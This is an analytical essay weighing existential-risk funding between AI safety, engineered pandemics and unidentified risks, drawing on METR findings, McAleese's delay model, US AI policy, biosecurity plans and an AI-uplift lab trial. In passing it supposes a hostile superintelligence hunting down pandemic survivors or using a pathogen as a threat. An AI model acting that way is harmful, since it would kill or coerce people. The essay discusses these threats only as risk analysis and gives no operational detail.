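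Progress is much less impressive on work that needs judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results and the finding that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. An AI that designed its own successor would have to choose research directions well, which is more like these tests than like fixing a program.

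Drawing on data about how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people have misread the trend altogether. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and the length of task that AI could complete reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts implied. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help, less than a year away. OpenAI's target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

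Recent forecasts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. Besides Cotra, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. These errors are a reason to expect capable AI somewhat sooner, though mostly for work that a computer can check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) seems a fair assessment of the situation that summer. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

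Short timelines strengthen the case for AI projects that experienced people can finish in a year or two, such as better monitoring of AI agents, but not for every kind of AI work. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish too late to help if Mowshowitz is right, but in good time if Naam is. A funder who is unsure which of them is right could pay for both short projects and doctorates.

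### Could safe AI deal with the other risks?

A safe superintelligence might protect people from asteroids, pathogens and any other dangers technology brings. Delaying AI gives researchers more time to make it safe but leaves humanity exposed to those dangers for longer. McAleese tries to work out which effect is larger.

He uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people stay in a vulnerable position. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, so waiting doesn't add to it and can reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

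McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research would take about 50 years to bring that chance close to zero. On that basis, each year of delay in building superintelligence removes about one percentage point of AI risk. Ord's figures for natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3% per century, or 0.003 percentage points a year. If those were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

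Engineered pandemics and other new technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's estimates of their risk this century total about 8%, not far below his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that building superintelligence sooner might reduce total risk if these dangers are larger than AI risk or growing. But whether to wait another year depends on how much risk that year adds and removes. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.09 percentage points a year, so by McAleese's guess a year of delay removes about eleven times as much risk as it adds. Delay stops being worthwhile if a year of alignment research removes less than 0.09 points, or if the other technologies become more than ten times as dangerous as Ord's average.

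Nearly all of this argument depends on the guess of one point a year, which McAleese calls very uncertain. If returns to alignment research diminish, the first years of delay are worth the most, so waiting a decade could be wise even if waiting centuries would be foolish. A delay can also backfire, because computer chips keep getting cheaper and more groups, including some with no safety staff, may be able to build a superintelligence by the time it ends.

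Actual delays have been short. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If this postponed superintelligence itself by six weeks, it would reduce the risk from AI by about 0.12 percentage points on McAleese's guess, which is the same order of magnitude as the risk from a year of exposure to all the other new technologies. It probably achieves much less, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and the others can keep training.

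If safe AI would end the other risks, people need to survive them only until it arrives, which increases the share of the budget that should go to AI. If it arrives in ten years and Ord's pandemic and unforeseen risks are spread evenly over the century, each of those risks is about 0.34% before then, compared with 3.3% over the whole century. With the same 10% risk from AI, logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the best split between AI, engineered pandemics and unidentified technologies moves from 60/20/20 to about 94/3/3. If safe AI takes 50 years, the split is about 75/12.5/12.5.

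This argument could fail in three ways. Safe AI might not end the other risks, for instance if many competing groups have powerful systems and some use them to make weapons. AI might also make the other dangers worse before it can stop them. If half of the century's pandemic and unforeseen risk falls in the ten years before a safe superintelligence, AI's share drops from 94% back to about 75%. Finally, if governments and companies slow AI down, people will be exposed to pathogens for longer, so work on pandemics becomes more valuable. McAleese therefore recommends work on all existential risks, partly because it would make a long delay safer.

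Some people use the same argument to support building AI faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, although the essay as a whole argues for slowing down. Cures would be enormously valuable, but most diseases don't threaten the species, so this is not an argument about existential risk. Even someone who wanted AI sooner for safety reasons would have little reason to donate towards it, because any donation would be tiny compared with what companies already spend.

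Like AI, conflict between great powers affects many risks at once. In a passage quoted in Eevee's discussion, Ord estimates that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so this is about 1.7 percentage points, half of what he assigns to engineered pandemics. Influence on other risks is therefore a reason to work on peace as well as AI.

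### Does the next researcher or dollar still help?

In 2022 Shah thought AI alignment was the most valuable area of existential risk to work on, other things being equal, partly because it was extremely neglected. He also saw it as a single technical problem that might have a single solution. But AI safety has since received much more money, and its main funders expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar added in 2026 does about 30% as much good as one added in 2025. On that basis, AI would still be ahead of other fields only if its lead had been large.

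Staff numbers have grown more slowly than funding, but companies are now adding people in large groups. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If returns are logarithmic, adding 130 people to the roughly 1,000 researchers already in alignment and control would lower the value of the next one by about 12%. That is much less than the fall for money, and some of the newcomers will work on ordinary computer security. A skilled person may therefore add more than a large donation.

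Whether anyone outside the companies can change what they do is a separate question. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that good practices spread between companies, and that rivals can adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This spread would help outside researchers too, since a useful technique can come from anywhere. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and he doesn't count how often rivals changed anything.

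The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that companies will change enough. As a first limit on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models lie between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days per model. Anthropic has therefore adopted less than a quarter of the wait he thinks every company should be required to observe.

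Outside researchers also have to work with weaker models. METR estimated a greater acceleration at Anthropic than the 1.7 times the company had published, because METR's staff saw results from unreleased models. Researchers without that access may be working on problems the companies have already moved past. Their best contributions are probably methods that work on many models, and independent checks that a company can't credibly do on itself.

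Some safety work may even increase the danger by helping companies build AI faster. Research that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Amodei acknowledges a related tradeoff in Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry, which gives it more influence over rivals but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even the best current practices fall far short of what is needed.

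A safety project can lose its benefits if it speeds up AI. Suppose a project makes the first superintelligence 0.02 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe but brings it forward by a week. At McAleese's rate of one point a year, losing a week adds 1/52 of a point, or about 0.019 points, to the risk, which cancels almost all of the benefit. McAleese thinks safety research is unlikely to backfire, and he is probably right about work such as detecting deception or securing a model against theft. But a project is more likely to speed up AI if a company would want the result for commercial reasons, so funders should still check each project for this.

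This work is also less valuable if sceptics about AI catastrophe are right. Eevee suggested that narrow AI services might do everything companies need, leaving little reason to build a general system that carries known risks. That looks less likely in 2026, because the leading companies are openly competing to build systems that can do research. Naam's doubts are harder to dismiss because they draw on how people use AI at work. If he is right, people will have longer to prepare, but slow progress this decade wouldn't make a powerful system safe whenever it arrives.

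### The separate case for AI policy

Technical research can't make every company use the safety methods it finds. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also called for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. Both companies may hope to shape the rules in their own favour, but the problem they describe is real. Someone who doubts that companies will listen to outside researchers therefore has more reason to work on laws.

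In 2022 one commenter advised people with policy skills to work on pandemics, or on risk management in general, because politicians were more willing to act and it was much clearer what they should do. Since then politicians have become far more interested in AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and states enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills that year (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

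The November 2026 US elections created further openings for AI policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill covering developers of the largest models. Politico reported that her version would add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

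Public interest in AI can come from concerns other than existential risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Many of these voters may care mainly about electricity bills. The firm expects openings for legislation but can't say what will pass, because different parties control the White House and Congress.

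A Utah bill shows how a chance to regulate AI can be lost. It would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee with no votes against it. The White House then called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

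People who favour early policy work often argue that the first rules will shape later ones. There is some evidence of this in Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act, which share a threshold: both cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A threshold can therefore spread before anyone knows how well it works. Early rules could also block better ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Another federal proposal would limit state laws for three years, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's objection that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". If progress continues at the pace METR found at Anthropic, those three years would bring as much progress as about six years at the earlier rate.

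But early drafts are also easy to change. The FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws lasted less than four months before Trahan published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws stand. This weakens the claim that early policy lasts, at least for bills that haven't become law, and strengthens the case for having people ready to comment while the text can still change.

Governments will also need experts who don't work for AI companies. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside testers to examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and he wants regulators to be able to block training or release. He suggests holding back models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say what those thresholds should be. If only company staff understand the systems well enough to choose them, companies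 will in effect set their own limits. METR's investigation of a single company took eleven weeks. The House caucus plans to rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services when something goes wrong, so an independent specialist whom legislators already trust could matter a great deal.

This makes the case for adding people to policy work stronger than the case for giving it unlimited money. A tenth group campaigning for AI safety may add little now that AI has become an election issue. Someone who can read a technical audit, explain it to a legislative committee and draft a workable threshold is harder to replace, and usually needs years of experience. A person with that experience in public health might still achieve more by working on pandemics, as the 2022 commenter advised, because retraining could take longer than the current opportunity in AI policy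 lasts.

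## What is the case for giving engineered pandemics the second share, or a larger one?

The main argument for giving engineered pandemics a large share of the effort, despite their lower estimated extinction risk, is that cheap and fairly well-understood protections are going unused. Advocates also argue that preventing a pandemic is worth a lot even if it would not have killed everyone.

### Why engineered organisms are hard to control

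No known disease combines the worst features of all the others. Rabies kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and chickenpox can reach more than 95% of a population, but natural selection is unlikely to produce one organism that does both. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) argue that biotechnology might produce one. The Soviet weapons programme had already developed agents that were more virulent than natural ones and harder to treat.

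Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that people can make pathogens worse than natural ones because engineers have outdone nature in many other fields, such as strong materials. The analogy is imperfect because a material only has to be strong, whereas a pathogen has to survive in a living host and spread.

Unlike uranium, organisms reproduce, so governments have no fixed stock of rare material to guard. Weapons work can also look like ordinary medicine. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie described a large Soviet plague institute where most staff thought they were protecting people from plague, while an inner circle used their results to make weapons. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive bioweapons programmes today.

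Attacking can also be much cheaper than defending. After 2001 the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population, whereas a researcher made a related virus for about $100,000. The defender therefore spent about 10,000 times as much, or perhaps 1,000 times as much if an attacker also has to pay for expertise. International oversight is also limited. In 2017 the support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million.

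### What preventing the worst case is worth

Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether it is better value to prevent extinction or to prevent smaller biological attacks. They had no past extinctions to count, so they estimated the risk in three ways:

- The 2008 Oxford survey gave medians of 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones by 2100.
- An American risk assessment put the yearly chance that research on dangerous pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic at 0.002–0.1%. They multiplied this by eight to cover deliberate misuse and other countries, and guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential.
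- Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. They extended this pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people and assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank expected this to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone who designed a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably design it to defeat medicine. They estimated that extinction would lose about 10^16 years of life. If the risk of extinction is 2%, each year of life saved costs $250 billion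 ÷ (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01), or about 12 cents.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, counting future people | Cost per life-year, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power law | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

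If the same money were spent on preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, each life-year saved would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million. Preventing extinction is therefore at least 100 times better value if future people count. With a 5% discount rate, which largely ignores distant generations, only the survey estimate stays below $100,000 per life-year, a common limit for health spending in rich countries.

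These figures compare one biological risk with another, so they don't show that biology deserves more effort than AI. The measure they describe would also cost $250 billion, about 140 times what eleven AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Even at a 2% risk, it would make extinction only 0.02 percentage points less likely, so a small community needs to find something much cheaper.

### What money can buy

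Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, presented a cheaper plan in the 2025 interview. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival within our lifetimes at 1–3%, and his team thinks the plan could at least halve that chance.

Prevention comes first and took most of his budget. It includes DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are and what they have ordered. He was still funding work on how to get better screening into regulation. The rest of the plan is meant to keep people alive until there is a treatment, if prevention fails.

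The simplest protection is a reusable silicone mask called an elastomeric respirator. It filters out 99% of particles, so if two people wear one, the exposure between them falls by a factor of 10,000. It lasts about 20 years in storage. The interviewer paid about $50 for his, and Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that he can get the price down to $10. At $10 each, masks for the 30 million people who have to go out to work would cost $300 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026 alone. Masks for all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million for each year of storage, compared with about $10 billion a year for missile defence. The US Department of Defense had ordered some, but Snyder-Beattie knew of no other large order, and the non-profit meant to organise a stockpile had barely started.

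People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean indoor air. About 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a fine filter. A disinfectant vapour that industry already produces in bulk might reduce airborne pathogens about 30-fold in a normally ventilated room, though researchers should first study the effects of breathing it for long periods. Ultraviolet lamps look promising but are too scarce to install everywhere within two years. Snyder-Beattie said that nobody in the world was working full-time on how to protect ordinary buildings in such an emergency.

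For early detection, his programme funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a team of about ten people who look for unfamiliar viruses by reading the genetic material in sewage from more than 20 American sites. The team expected that, by the end of 2025, they could detect a new virus before it had infected 1% of the population. In the United States that could still mean 3.4 million infections, and Snyder-Beattie admitted that this was "not very good". Detecting a virus at 0.1% would take roughly ten times as much sampling. The method is most useful against a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill.

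Vaccines and drugs would eventually have to end the emergency. The international goal is to have a vaccine within 100 days, but the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about 80% of people in China within six weeks, so masks and filters would have to protect people until then.

Much of this is still untested. When Snyder-Beattie gave the interview, he had not yet worn one of the masks for a full working week. He also said that the plan might fail if a nuclear war or a wave of cyberattacks happened at the same time as the pandemic. But the prices are low enough to leave a lot of room for error. If $10 billion of masks for a billion essential workers removed a tenth of a 2% risk, or 0.2 percentage points, they would be 250 times as effective per dollar as the health systems in the 2017 estimate.

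### How this compares with AI

It is easier to predict what money will buy in biosecurity than in AI safety. A donor who pays for 30 million masks knows how many will arrive and how much they filter, while a donor to alignment research can't know whether it will produce a method that works on much more capable systems. But neither donor knows how much their money reduces the risk of extinction. For masks, that depends on which pathogen appears and whether people wear them properly, so biosecurity probably has a smaller advantage in predictable risk reduction.

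The shortage of specialists in biology is a better argument. Snyder-Beattie estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies that cover the worst biological cases, while Todd counts about 1,000 researchers on AI alignment and control. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, the value of one more person is proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. With a 30% risk from AI and a 3% risk from biology, the next person is equally useful in either field. With Ord's figures of 10% and 3.3%, the next person does about 3.3 times as much good in biology.

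That second result is probably too favourable to biology, because health agencies and vaccine companies also do some work that would help in the worst cases. If that work is worth as much as another 230 specialists, biology's advantage disappears on Ord's figures. Still, the result gives someone who accepts that AI is the larger risk a good reason to work on pandemics.

RAND researchers also studied how several hazards might cause extinction and, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, found pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. This supports giving pandemics priority over those two. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, one of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. Tangible dangers are easier to plan for but not necessarily larger.

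### Would anyone survive?

The main objection to giving pandemics a large share is that some people would almost certainly survive one. In *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, Murphy (2021) points to government bunkers, submarine crews and the 100 to 200 uncontacted peoples. A few hundred or a few thousand survivors could probably rebuild over many generations, but a hostile superintelligence could hunt them down. A commenter with the initials ASB, apparently Snyder-Beattie, said he works on biosecurity but agreed that this makes AI substantially more important than biology for anyone concerned only with the long-term future.

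History fits this argument fairly well. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population after Europeans brought several new diseases at once, one of the worst collapses on record. A 98% loss today would leave 160 million people alive.

David Thorstad also thinks people exaggerate the danger. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023) discusses Ord's argument that as biotechnology spreads, thousands or millions of times more people will be able to cause a catastrophe, so it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. One weakness of this argument is that cheaper tools first give people access to what experts can already make. If no expert can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, adding more amateurs doesn't change that. Thorstad has also written that experts widely consider existential risk from biology this century to be quite low. One reader objected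 that he had cited only three sources for this, which is too few to establish what most experts think.

A first reply is that survivors might not recover. Snyder-Beattie compares civilisation to a bicycle, which is hard to get going again once it has lost momentum. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the few people who have studied whether he is right, thinks global catastrophes are unlikely to kill everyone (80,000 Hours, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). If she is right, the risk of extinction after a collapse is low, though survivors could still end up with a permanently worse society.

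Attackers could also release several pathogens together. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the worst attacks might come from a state releasing its whole arsenal. Combining pathogens would make treatment much harder and kill more people in connected places, but a submarine crew isolated enough to avoid one disease would probably avoid the others too. Isolation would help much less against something that persisted in soil and plants, as mirror bacteria might, because survivors would eventually have to come out for food.

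Another commenter on Murphy's post pointed out that whoever released the pathogen might prepare their own shelter and then kill the survivors by conventional means. This is a stronger reply because it doesn't require the disease to reach everyone, but it does require an attacker who stays organised while the rest of the world collapses. A government or a sufficiently capable AI might manage that.

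Murphy's argument matters much less to people who also care about catastrophes short of extinction. The 2008 survey's median estimates were 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people and 2% for one that kills everyone, which leaves about 8% for pandemics that kill at least a billion but leave survivors. Taken at face value, that 8% implies at least 80 million expected deaths. That figure alone doesn't put pandemics ahead of AI, because the survey's 5% chance of extinction by AI implies about 400 million expected deaths at today's population. If biological attacks follow a power law, a few enormous events account for most of the expected deaths, so even someone who counts only present lives should prepare mainly for the worst attacks.

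### How much does AI raise the risk?

If AI makes biological attacks easier, the pandemic budget should perhaps grow as AI becomes more capable. Sceptics at first argued that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine can find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, replies in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people would fail to find and assemble the information themselves. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and judged it early-stage and often speculative, though better evidence has appeared since.

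SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about what went wrong in difficult virus experiments. According to Moulange, specialists scored 22% on questions in their own areas and the best teams about 40%, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. Much of the practical knowledge needed to answer isn't in textbooks, and many experts had expected the lack of it to hold amateurs back. But the test doesn't measure the ability to carry out an experiment.

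In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a virology test. Most expected AI to take until after 2030 to do this, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

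The experts also thought that safeguards would work. Their median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models' weights private and stopped users from getting round the safety rules, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. These measures removed about 90% of the increase. These are opinions about hypothetical situations, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from extinction.

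*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that stand in for the main stages of building a virus. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference.

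AI may still have helped people in the trial. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it over the eight weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

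The trial weakens the inference from test scores to real danger. Participants could use o3, the model that had matched the virologists, but it gave them no clear advantage on the main measure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, the 65 who answered again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Respondents in these two studies therefore underestimated how fast AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work.

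The trial is also already partly out of date, because it used models from mid-2025. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the trial provides little evidence about trained scientists, who can tell when a model is wrong, or about state programmes, which worry Moulange more. He also points to a specialised AI model that designed new bacteria-infecting viruses, some of which worked better than any known natural ones. *Risky Business*, a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, predicts that automated laboratories will remove the need for years of hands-on training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

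AI companies judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold of biological danger. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 assessments from OpenAI and Anthropic among the knowledge-based tests that may overestimate how much AI helps in a laboratory. Crossing a threshold can therefore be a good reason for precautions without showing that amateurs can now make a weapon. A finding that a model is below the threshold applies only to that model and the abilities its testers managed to bring out.

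### Which measures count towards both risks?

A funder who budgets separately for AI and pandemics can count the same danger twice. Suppose Ord's 10% for AI and his 3.3% for engineered pandemics both include the same percentage point of risk from pathogens made with AI's help. The combined risk is then about 12.3%. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, 73% of the money for these two hazards should go to AI alone, 19% to pandemics alone and 8% to the overlap. With the same split, a funder who counts the overlap as pandemic work will report giving pandemics 27%, and one who counts it as AI work will report 19%.

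Spending on masks, clean air and early detection should count partly as spending on AI risk. A hostile AI can't catch a disease, so it could use one against people, or threaten to, without endangering itself. Snyder-Beattie argues that good defences would make this strategy less attractive. Partly because of AI progress, he wants the plan in place within about two and a half years of the interview, or by early 2028. Not all AI safety work reduces pandemic risk, however. Research that makes a model obey its user doesn't stop a user who wants a biological weapon, unless the developer also trains the model to refuse.

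Safeguards on AI models reduce both risks, but they are hard to enforce once a company has released a model that anyone can copy and alter. DNA screening doesn't depend on whether a customer used a model, or which one. Someone with perfect instructions still has to obtain physical materials, and a DNA company can refuse the order.

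## Why set effort aside for risks nobody has identified?

Lists of the gravest dangers tend to go out of date within a generation, so a community that funds work only on the dangers listed today may miss something important. That is a reason to set aside some effort for unidentified risks, though not necessarily much. The right amount depends on whether a search could find new dangers in time, and on how much protection people can build without knowing what the dangers will be.

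### What earlier lists missed

A careful list of risks written in 1930 would probably have put war and pandemics at the top, because people remembered the First World War and the 1918 flu. Nobody could have explained how a nuclear weapon might work, since physicists had not yet discovered the neutron, the particle that sets off a chain reaction. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how, on 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed and went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The novelist H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1914, but a list of every weapon in fiction would have been too long to use.

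If people had listed the greatest threats to humanity in 1970, nuclear war would have come first, and many would have added overpopulation. They would probably have missed engineered pandemics and nuclear winter. Biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972, and scientists didn't work out until the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. A few people might have listed AI, because the mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But hardly anyone would have ranked AI near the top.

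These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people choose them for what the lists got wrong. The 1970 list, for instance, included nuclear war, which is still worth worrying about. Whether a list missed something also depends on how broad its entries are. "New weapons" on a 1930 list would have covered the atomic bomb, and "engineered pandemics" in the 2008 Oxford survey arguably covers mirror bacteria, though probably few participants had them in mind. A list broad enough to miss nothing would be too vague to help anyone decide what to prepare for.

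Funders can also revise their lists every year, so the main benefit of searching is revising them earlier. Szilard's walk came twelve years before Hiroshima. For someone hoping to prevent a nuclear arms race, most of the value of a search would have come from using those years.

### Worrying about a technology too soon

People can also give a new technology too much attention. In 2008, participants in the Oxford survey rated molecular nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, but these weapons get little attention now.

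In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse still consider atomic-scale manufacturing dangerous. They describe the eventual goal as a printer that could assemble almost any stable structure of atoms. Cells already do something similar when they build proteins, so some version of the technology is possible. Such a printer could make medicines and computer chips, but also swarms of tiny armed drones. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to arrive late, after AI has transformed research, and they see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people develop expertise.

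The mistake in 2008 may therefore have been about timing. The survey asked about extinction by 2100, so nobody can yet say that the estimate for nanotechnology was wrong. But money spent then on defences against nanotechnology weapons would have targeted machines that still don't exist, while AI safety had very few researchers. To search well, people have to estimate when a danger will arrive as well as how bad it could be, and be willing to drop a danger that isn't getting closer.

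### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball, and Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than care.

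He illustrates the point with nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs rare materials, but Szilard couldn't have known that on his walk. If sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, any capable science student could eventually have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

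The "vulnerable world hypothesis" is Bostrom's claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless they change how they govern the world. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation here means the deaths of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, which would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

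Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, we don't know when the black ball would be drawn, and it could be a technology people have already thought of. One of his main examples is a form of do-it-yourself biology that would let almost anyone kill millions, and people already worry about that. The hypothesis is therefore a better argument for taking dangerous technology seriously in general than for funding a search for unidentified kinds.

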